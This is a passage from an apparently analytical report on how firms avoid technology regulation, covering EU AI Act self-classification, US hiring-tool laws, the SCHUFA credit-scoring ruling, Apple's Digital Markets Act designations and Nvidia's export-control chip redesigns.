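The human veneer looks like the weakest of these strategies, at least for the ranking tool. The definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, and it requires only some degree of independence from human involvement. The tool scores 300 CVs without a person choosing any of the scores. Yew and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a veneer may not reduce the danger, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice.

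Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the Act, so their taxonomy is a set of hypotheses. It can help readers find weak points in the Act's text, but it cannot show which strategies firms use or how often. The EU's register of exempted systems may eventually provide better evidence, but only about providers that use the Article 6(3) exceptions openly.

### Checks on self-classification

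No official has to approve a provider's decision that one of these exceptions applies. The provider must write an assessment before the system goes on the market. According to the European Commission, it should describe the system's intended purpose and explain:

1. why the system falls within Annex III;
2. which exception applies, and why;
3. why the system does not profile anyone.

The provider keeps this document and shows it to the authorities on request. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. Before buying a tool, a supermarket could check the database to see whether the vendor relied on an exception.

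National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to circumvent those requirements.

The written assessment is useful because it commits the provider to an account of its system. If a company writes that its software only organises documents and then advertises it as a way to find the most reliable staff, an investigator can compare the two texts. Patent applicants take a similar risk when they sign declarations about an invention. But a patent examiner reads every application before granting a patent, whereas an authority reads an AI Act assessment only if it decides to ask for it.

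The fine for circumvention also requires evidence of motive. A provider that called its ranking tool a search engine could say that it honestly misread the rules, and this may be hard to disprove without internal messages. Detailed official examples help, even if they are not binding, because a company whose product closely matches one of the Commission's high-risk examples will struggle to claim that it made an honest mistake.

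### What the July 2026 regulation changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 shortened the registration form for exempted systems but did not amend the four exceptions, the profiling rule, the duty to write an assessment or the authorities' power to review it. On the form, providers must still state the system's intended purpose and the exception they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for considering the system exempt or list the member states where they sell it. EU legislators described registration as crucial for public accountability, but the public will now see which exception a provider chose without learning why. Someone whom the ranking tool had rejected would need an authority's help to check the provider's reasoning.

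The regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. It can carry out inspections, impose fines and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and it must publish its decisions. It would normally supervise an assistant sold by one of the large model developers, while a national authority would usually supervise a ranking tool that a small firm built on someone else's model. This division seems sensible, because general assistants are the systems whose classification depends most on the wording of their documents, and a national authority may have few people able to examine those documents.

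Legislators postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in Annex I products. They blamed delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

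A provider may gain more from the Act's grace period than from the postponement. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date escapes the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. The regulation's recitals explain that one unit is enough, so later units of the same type and model are covered too. A company that sells its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same version for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

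This gives the company a reason to launch early and then describe each update as minor. Such software changes often. If the provider retrains the scoring model on new hiring data but leaves the rest of the product alone, applicants may get quite different scores from a tool with the same name and screens. The provider will also be the first to decide whether the retraining is a significant change of design.

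For products, the European Union narrowed what counts as a safety component, with the effect on the lift described earlier. It kept the test of whether a failure would endanger people, which does not depend on the provider's wording. The regulation also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so requirements for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law.

Annex III has no comparable test for hiring. Unfairly excluding hundreds of people does not make a ranking tool a hiring system. The tool must be intended for hiring, or at least appear to be once officials have read all the provider's documents.

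Legislators wrote a broader test elsewhere in the same regulation. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The provider of an image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by forbidding these images in its terms of service.

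The same test would be much more burdensome in hiring. Almost any capable assistant can rank CVs, so a rule based on foreseeable use could make nearly all such assistants high-risk. A provider could avoid that by making its assistant refuse to rank CVs, but the assistant would then also have to refuse some harmless requests, such as a student's request for comments on three versions of a CV. Legislators may reasonably have accepted that burden for intimate images but not for office software.

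### Too broad or too easy to escape

The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald observes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. Under the draft, an online platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for households would be high-risk because its ranking affects their access to work. A firm's tool for shortlisting apprentices would be too. A general assistant could also fall into the category if the company selling it did not exclude hiring clearly enough.

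Businesses can object that this imposes heavy duties on products that do little harm. EU legislators accepted a similar argument when they narrowed the definition of a safety component, and they reported that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The objection is strongest for small providers, since a cost of several hundred thousand euros could end a modest product. It is weaker for the ranking tool, because that tool determines whose application gets read.

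The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has criticised the self-assessed exceptions as one of the Act's loopholes, and Yew and colleagues cite other scholars who agree. The draft addresses part of this criticism by interpreting the exceptions narrowly and assessing split systems as a whole. But the provider still applies the test first, and an authority may never check the result.

Both complaints can be right, because one is about how much the category covers and the other is about who applies it. A firm that follows the Commission's broad reading pays for compliance, while a competitor that calls the same ranking tool a document search pays very little until an authority investigates. Narrowing the category would reduce the first firm's costs but would not make the second firm's description more accurate.

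## Hiring and credit laws that depend on whether a person makes the decision

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reviews its rankings. Several American laws cover such a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. An employer can therefore avoid these laws without changing the software, by giving a person a larger role or by claiming that the person already has one. The description of that role comes mainly from the employer rather than from the company that built the tool.

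### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", and Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes the full definition. A tool meets it only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, produces a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

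An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 15/20, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low published figure could attract a discrimination suit, which gives employers a reason to avoid the audit besides its price.

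In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant substantially assists the recruiter. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, NYC DCWP (2023), gave the phrase a narrower meaning in its final rule. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it, an employer falls under the law only if it does one of three things:

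- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a different conclusion that came from human judgement or other factors.

A score that counts exactly as much as the interview is therefore outside the law, unless the employer uses it to overrule someone.

### Weights on paper

Suppose the supermarket chain has interviewed ten candidates for store manager and ranks them by a total score, with the tool's score weighted at 40% and the interview at 60%. The tool's score is not the heaviest criterion, so the chain can conclude that the law doesn't apply. If the form instead listed the interview as two criteria, "communication" and "knowledge of retail", at 30% each, the tool's score would be the heaviest and the law would apply. The chain would choose the same person either way. An employer can therefore avoid the definition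 by merging criteria on a form, which is the reverse of splitting.

The stated weight also says little about how much the score matters. Suppose one candidate has a tool score of 90 and an interview mark of 70, and another has 50 and 75. Their totals are

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78 and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 65.

The first candidate wins easily despite the worse interview. When interviewers score nearly everyone between 70 and 75, the tool's scores determine the ranking, whatever weight the form gives them.

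The chain would have more difficulty at the earlier stage, where the tool ranks 300 CVs and the recruiter reads only the top 20. The ranking was the only factor for the other 280 applicants, so the rule covers the tool. The chain could have the recruiter open all 300 files with the score on the screen, and state that experience and qualifications count for at least as much as the score. At 20 seconds a file, this would take an hour and 40 minutes. The recruiter may reject the same 280 people, but the chain can now describe its process in a way that puts the tool outside the law.

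That would be avoision if the recruiter's glance changed nothing. If the recruiter reads the files and sometimes picks a good applicant from the bottom of the list, the law has changed the employer's process in a way its drafters presumably wanted, even though this employer would describe its process in the same words as one whose recruiter only glances.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had published a bias audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice for candidates.

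These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may use one in a way the rule doesn't cover, may have misjudged whether the rule applies, or may have ignored the law. An applicant who finds no audit or notice on the employer's website can't tell which, because employers have discretion over whether they are in scope. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

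Nearly all the audits that the researchers found showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits are a poor sample.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department.

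Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department received very few complaints and did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help in deciding whether a tool met the definition. Even apart from the misdirected calls, the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants learn about a tool mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself outside the law does not send one.

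The 17 potential problems the Comptroller identified concern companies that had published something. They don't show how many others wrongly excluded themselves, which is harder to find out. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and, where appropriate, will interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The interviews may be more useful, because a demonstration can show a tool's score but not how much attention a recruiter gives it.

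### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When the governor signed the bill, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

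The new law covers a tool that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses an earlier proposal with the same phrase, called it a higher bar than the old test. It may be, depending on what counts as trivial.

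In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor and invited comments. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may not be substantial if other information played a "significantly larger role". The law firm Fisher Phillips observed in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that Standard 2 gives employers room to argue that a person's own analysis drove the decision.

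The department adopted Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Legislators had removed the words "substantial factor" from the statute, and the draft rules would restore them. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December, although the attorney general must adopt some of the rules by 1 January.

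The draft is stricter in one respect, because it presumes that a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, if the decision-maker saw it or it filtered what they saw, and if the outcome agreed with it. The employer then has to show otherwise. Under Standard 1, it could do so by proving that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it can show that the recruiter understood the subject, had authority to decide and independently reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome.

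Proof of this kind is much easier to assemble afterwards than a record of a judgement made before the score appeared. A recruiter who has seen a score of 35 can usually find something in the CV that is consistent with a rejection.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds. The objection is correct, since agreement doesn't show that the tool caused the decision. But a presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer has nearly all of it. Crenshaw's better point is that some employers would stop paying for careful human review if it made no difference to their legal position.

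Consumer groups think the draft is already too lenient. The privacy organisation EPIC testified in October that many of the rules would let companies that use these tools keep avoiding responsibility.

### Summaries and chatbots in Colorado

The Colorado statute also excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer might therefore replace the ranking tool with a language model that condenses each CV into two lines. The exclusion fits if those lines list past jobs and dates, but a recruiter may react to "limited leadership experience, frequent moves" just as they would to a low score. The department's proposed rules partly address this by counting any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, but a model can also influence a reader by choosing which true facts to include.

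Colorado's law excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use. The general assistant in the EU example is similar, but Colorado's exclusion is explicit in the statute, and the terms of use alone do not satisfy it. The exclusion would not obviously protect an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, because someone then intends it for a consequential decision.

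### California's human reviewer

California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces a person only if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who

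1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employer can meet the first and last conditions with a training course and a job description. Only the second concerns what the reviewer does with a particular applicant, and it does not specify how much analysis is enough. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain levels of revenue or data use, which excludes most small companies. Colorado's law has no such limit.

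The table applies the three tests to the supermarket's 300 CVs.

| Test | Recruiter reads only the top 20 | Recruiter glances at all 300 with scores visible |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Outside, if the score is not the heaviest criterion and overrules nobody |
| California | Covered, at least for the 280 unread CVs | Outside, if the glance counts as analysis |
| Colorado, October draft | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut for the 280 | Presumed covered where the outcome matches the score, unless the employer proves independent review |

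Industry groups have pressed Colorado to move towards California's rule, which covers a tool only if it more or less controls the decision. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, cited the Californian wording and asked Colorado to presume that the law does not cover general-purpose tools where a person "retains full decision authority". SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, wanted the law to cover only technology that makes, replaces or "materially drives" the final decision. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) would limit the law to decisions without meaningful human involvement. The technology association CTA would exempt any output that a person with override authority independently reviews.

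These groups reasonably worry about burden, because software now plays some part in most office decisions and people would learn little from a notice about every one. But most of their proposals depend on how much authority a reviewer has or on an undefined degree of involvement. The supermarket's recruiter had full authority to reject the tool's advice even while leaving 280 CVs unread.

Other states use different wording. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, combines both Colorado phrases to cover output that is "a substantial factor used to materially influence" an employment decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring and other covered decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. Adding a human reviewer would help an Illinois employer less, because the prohibition depends on the effect of using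 AI rather than on whether a person makes the final decision.

### A credit score as the decision

In Europe, a credit agency argued that its customers made the decisions, and lost. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

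The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the decision was the lender's refusal, a bank employee's involvement might have taken it outside the article. SCHUFA's score would then have been only a preparatory step, much like the one a provider can claim under the EU AI Act's exceptions.

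In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice went through the article's three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
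3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so this condition was met too.

The score was therefore an automated decision, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the court treated scoring as the decision, and any review by a bank employee came later, it did not have to find out whether anyone at the bank had thought about OQ's application.

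The court supported this reading by pointing to the risk of circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic behind its score, and the bank, which might have such a duty, generally would not know the logic. Two companies could therefore split a decision so that neither was both required and able to explain it to the applicant. The three CV modules from three vendors raise the same problem, which the court solved here by giving the duty to the company that had the information.

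The ruling does not ban credit scoring. Automated decisions remain lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The German court doubted that Germany's scoring law validly authorised such decisions, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

It is less certain how far the reasoning extends, because the court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score before it draws strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court took the banks' behaviour from the German court's description. A refusal rate of 98% after low scores would presumably be enough, while 60% might not. The agency's legal position therefore depends on what its customers do. The agency may not know what they do, but it can try to influence it on paper, for example by requiring every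 lender to promise that it will consider other information.

It is also unclear whether the ruling applies when a bank calculates its own score and an employee signs the refusal. The court stressed that three parties were involved, and the gap in information would not arise in the same way within one bank. But the court's broad reading of "decision" might still apply.

The ruling could cover some suppliers of hiring software and not others. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. A company that scores job applicants on its own account and sells the results to employers looks much like SCHUFA. The ruling is harder to apply to a company that only runs software on an employer's instructions, because the question before the court concerned a score passed between two organisations that were each responsible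 for their own use of the data.

### Evidence that a person decides

A court or regulator that wants to check whether a system is used as described needs evidence of how the human reviewer behaves. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the tool's output. A very low rate suggests rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the tool is good and the reviewer agrees with it.

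A blind comparison can help separate the two. Suppose the supermarket removes the scores from old applications, has its recruiters decide them afresh, and finds that they disagree with the tool in 15 cases out of 100. In live work on similar applications, where they can see the scores, they disagree in only 2 out of 100. The recruiters seem to defer to the tool in 13 of the 15 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, or about 87%. They may sometimes be right to defer, if the score draws attention to something they had missed. Having a good reason would matter under California's test, which concerns whether a person analysed the case, but much less under Colorado's, because the score still affects the outcome when a reviewer changes a decision because of it.

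Changing the scores would address Crenshaw's objection about causation more directly. The supermarket could show recruiters the same CVs from past applicants, with the real score on some and a score 20 points higher on others, chosen at random. If recruiters shortlist 30% of the first group and 55% of the second, the score is influencing their decisions, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. An employer could not fairly do this to live applicants, and recruiters may be more careful when they know someone is testing them.

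Once a regulator relies on override rates, employers can also inflate them. A manager could tell recruiters to reverse 5% of the tool's recommendations, and they could comply by swapping the applicants ranked 20th and 21st. A regulator would learn more from how often reviewers advance applicants the tool ranked low. In the supermarket's original process, that never happened because nobody opened the 280 lowest-ranked files. The recruiter could still have reported a high override rate if they had rejected half of the top 20.

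The time a recruiter spends on each file is more useful for disproving review than for proving it. Twenty seconds is too short to weigh a two-page CV against a job description, so a log full of such entries undermines a claim of independent analysis. A log showing three minutes per file is weaker evidence that review took place, because the recruiter may have been doing something else. Reviewing 300 CVs at three minutes each would take 15 hours, compared with 100 minutes at twenty seconds each, and would use up much of the labour the tool was supposed to save. An employer that reports both thorough review and large savings should have to explain how it achieved both.

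Formal authority to override the system is the weakest evidence that a person makes the decision. The Colorado statute sets a fuller standard for the review that a rejected person can request. The reviewer must be trained, consider primary evidence and "not default to the system output". Even under that standard, a recruiter will learn to agree with the system if they must write a justification for every override but not for every agreement.

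Much of this evidence exists only if the employer keeps it. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years, but it defines a deployer as someone who uses a covered tool, so an employer that believes the law does not cover its tool can also conclude that it does not have to keep records. The draft presumption partly corrects this, because an employer without records would struggle to rebut it. New York City's rule has no such presumption, and an employer there can decide that its recruiters outweigh the tool without measuring what those recruiters do.

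## Apple's browsers and Nvidia's chips under numeric thresholds

Companies have found ways to contest or avoid definitions based on the number of people who use a browser and the rate at which a chip transfers data, though both are much easier to measure than a recruiter's influence on a decision. In 2023 Apple argued that its web browser was three browsers, two of which had too few users for an EU law to cover automatically. Nvidia responded to American export controls by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections. Neither dispute concerns a rule on AI models, but in both an authority had to respond to what a company had done, and the model rules have produced hardly any such cases yet.

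### The gatekeeper thresholds

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The duties attach to particular "core platform services", such as an app store, a browser or an operating system. The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) explains that a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide a service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and hold an entrenched position. The Act presumes these three things from numbers:

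- **Impact:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states.
- **Gateway:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Entrenched position:** those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

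Apple's value is far above the financial threshold, so its position depended on user numbers, which depend on what counts as one service. Suppose 40 million people use a browser only on phones and another 10 million use it only on tablets. If the phone and tablet versions count as one browser, it has 50 million users and exceeds the threshold of 45 million, but if they count as two, neither reaches it.

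Legislators foresaw that companies might split services to get below the thresholds. Under Article 13, a company that does so by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" can still be a gatekeeper. Under the Act's annex, companies must not separate services of the same type mainly by web address or geography, but must treat them as distinct if end users or business users use them for different purposes.

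### Three browsers and five app stores

In July 2023 Apple notified the Commission that the iPhone versions of its app store, operating system and browser exceeded the thresholds. It maintained that Safari on the iPad and Safari on the Mac were separate browsers that fell below them. It also counted its app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch as five separate stores, of which only the iPhone's exceeded the thresholds. If Apple had won, it would still have been a gatekeeper, but the duties for browsers and app stores would have applied only on the iPhone.

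Apple argued that each version of Safari was closely tied to its device. For example, the iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar showing open tabs and bookmarks, but the iPhone version did not. Apple also said that people browsed different content on each device, and in different situations. Its app stores, it said, had different catalogues and search results, and developers chose which devices to build for. Apple also noted that the Act defines an app as software that runs on "an operating system", and took this to mean that a store belongs to the system its apps run on.

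The European Commission accepted many of these differences but thought they concerned the devices. On any device, people use Safari to reach web pages and the App Store to get apps. The Commission also found that Safari synchronised passwords, bookmarks and tabs across devices, and that developers could build a website in much the same way for all of them. Apple itself advertised "Same Safari. Different device" on its website. On the App Store, Apple applied one set of review guidelines, accepted one account, and let developers sell an app for every device in a single purchase.

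Apple and the Commission described the purpose of the app stores at different levels of generality. Both "distributes apps for watches" and "distributes apps" accurately describe the Apple Watch store. Someone who needs a watch app can't get it from the television store, so the two stores are not substitutes for that customer. American courts face a similar choice when they decide whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. The Commission had more guidance from the statute, which defines browsers and app stores without mentioning any particular device. The Commission added that a different analysis applies under competition law, where the same services might count as separate markets.

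### The iPad's operating system

Apple did persuade the Commission that it had five operating systems. iPhones and iPads shared one until 2019, when Apple introduced a separate system, iPadOS, for the iPad. The Commission initially considered the two a single service. Apple then supplied data on how people used them and a list of 30 functions available on only one of the two, such as stylus and mouse support on the iPad and phone calls on the iPhone. The Commission concluded that an operating system exists to control a particular device, so the device is part of its purpose.

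Apple separated the systems three years before the EU adopted the Act, so it was probably not trying to escape the thresholds. The separation still affected the result. According to the European Commission, iPadOS had fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU in 2021, so the presumption did not apply to it.

The Act lets the Commission designate a service below the thresholds if it meets the three underlying requirements, and the AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate models below the compute threshold. The Commission opened an investigation into iPadOS in September 2023, on the day it designated the iPhone's operating system, and designated iPadOS in April 2024. CDE Almería's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act* reports that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, and that its number of end users was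 close to the threshold and likely to rise. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, promised to investigate other services below the thresholds if they looked like important gateways, according to RTTNews' *EU Designates Apple's iPadOS As Gatekeeper*.

A company above the thresholds can also escape designation. Apple accepted that its messaging service, iMessage, was above them, but argued that it was outside the legal category because users did not pay for it. The Commission rejected this argument because customers paid for iMessage when they bought the devices. Apple also argued that iMessage was not an important gateway for businesses. After investigating how much businesses relied on it, the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate it, so Apple avoided the duties even though its argument about the legal category had failed. Two years later, Apple successfully argued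 against the designation of two more services. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) cites the low use of Apple Maps in the EU and the very limited scale of Apple Ads.

### The General Court's ruling

Apple challenged the App Store decision in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, but did not contest the finding that Safari was one browser. On 8 July 2026, the court held that the five stores were a single service (General Court, 2026). The Act's definition of an app store does not depend on the device or operating system, and under its recitals, definitions should be technology-neutral. The court inferred from this that legislators did not want a service's classification to vary with a gatekeeper's technical choices.

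Apple complained that the Commission was inconsistent to accept that it had five operating systems but only one app store. The court answered that the Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls, whereas its definition of an app store contains no such link. The distinction is reasonable, but a company could hardly have been sure of it beforehand, since the Commission itself at first took a different view of the iPad's operating system.

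Apple also objected that the Commission's approach would automatically cover every future Apple app store, such as the one for its Vision Pro headset. The General Court replied that the decision covered only the stores Apple had notified. The reasoning would still make it hard for Apple to argue that a store for a new device was a separate service.

Article 13 had only a minor role. The court mentioned it when explaining that the Commission may consider all relevant facts before deciding whether several services are really one. The Commission need not accept the company's description of them. But the Commission had based its decision on the stores' common purpose, and had not found that Apple split anything to escape the thresholds. The case is therefore little evidence of how Article 13 would work against a company that deliberately broke up a service.

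Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple's Appeal on its Designation Decision* describes the judgment as another example of the court deferring to the Commission. That deference has limits, since a month earlier the court had annulled the Commission's designation of Meta for its Marketplace service, as reported in Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026).

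### A chip with slower connections

Nvidia changed both its product and the product's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, released controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, they covered chips that could both perform about 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and transfer data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

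By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that the other key specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. According to Fortune (2023), the controls had threatened to cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

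The A800 was further below the limit than it had to be. Nvidia could have sold a chip with a transfer rate of 500, and HotHardware wondered whether the company was saving that option for the following year. Japanese car makers, by contrast, had added just enough weight to move their cars into the next class.

The lower transfer rate matters because developers train large models on many chips at once. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic and then exchanges results with the others. An A800 does the arithmetic as fast as an A100 but takes 1.5 times as long over the exchange. If exchanging data takes up a fraction f of the time on A100s, the same work on A800s takes

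(1 − f) + 1.5f = 1 + 0.5f

times as long. When f is 10%, training takes 5% longer, and when f is 30%, it takes 15% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by having chips exchange data while they calculate, and a customer can also buy a few more chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on H800s.

Nvidia argued that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Euronews (2022) reports that Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. The defence is strong because officials had chosen both measurements and published the figures, and by including a transfer rate they had implied that a fast chip with slower connections was acceptable. If they believed that slower connections would hold back the uses they worried about, Nvidia had done what the rule encouraged.

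This defence is weak because, as the calculation above shows, customers lost little of the capability that mattered for training. If the rule was meant to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, selling the A800 was avoision as Yew and colleagues define it. But much of the fault lay with the rule, because a modest change in one number was enough to exempt a chip.

### The October 2023 rule and the H20

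A year later, the bureau issued a new rule, which took effect on 16 November 2023. National Law Review explains that it dropped the transfer-rate criterion, kept the existing performance threshold and added one for "performance density", meaning performance relative to the chip's area. The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100, so the new rule covered it.

The table shows how the two rules treated the older pair of chips.

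| Chip | Above the performance threshold | Transfer rate | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes | 600 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | Yes | 400 GB/s | Not restricted | Restricted |

Under the 2022 rule, a chip had to exceed both limits to be covered, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by reducing whichever property was easier to give up. The 2023 rule covers a chip that exceeds either of its limits, so a manufacturer has to stay below both. Measuring density also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a chip with an area of 800 square millimetres and a performance of 800 units would exceed a hypothetical performance limit of 500. If a manufacturer replaced it with four chips, each with a quarter of the area and performance, each would be well below that limit, but their density would still be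 1 unit per square millimetre, the same as the original's.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. This time it had to reduce processing performance, which made the H20 much less useful for training than the H800. The H20 still had a large, fast memory, which is useful for running trained models. The new rule therefore restricted Nvidia's chips more than the old one had, but mainly for training, and developers have since come to rely more on computation after training.

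Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that policy three months later. The chip itself had not changed, so a manufacturer that had followed the published limits could no longer assume that it would be allowed to sell its chip.

### Licences and remote access in 2026

In January 2026 the bureau replaced an effective presumption of denial with case-by-case licensing for some more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions. The sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must have compliance and screening procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

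Records released by a congressional committee show that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, to the Chinese military. But in July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

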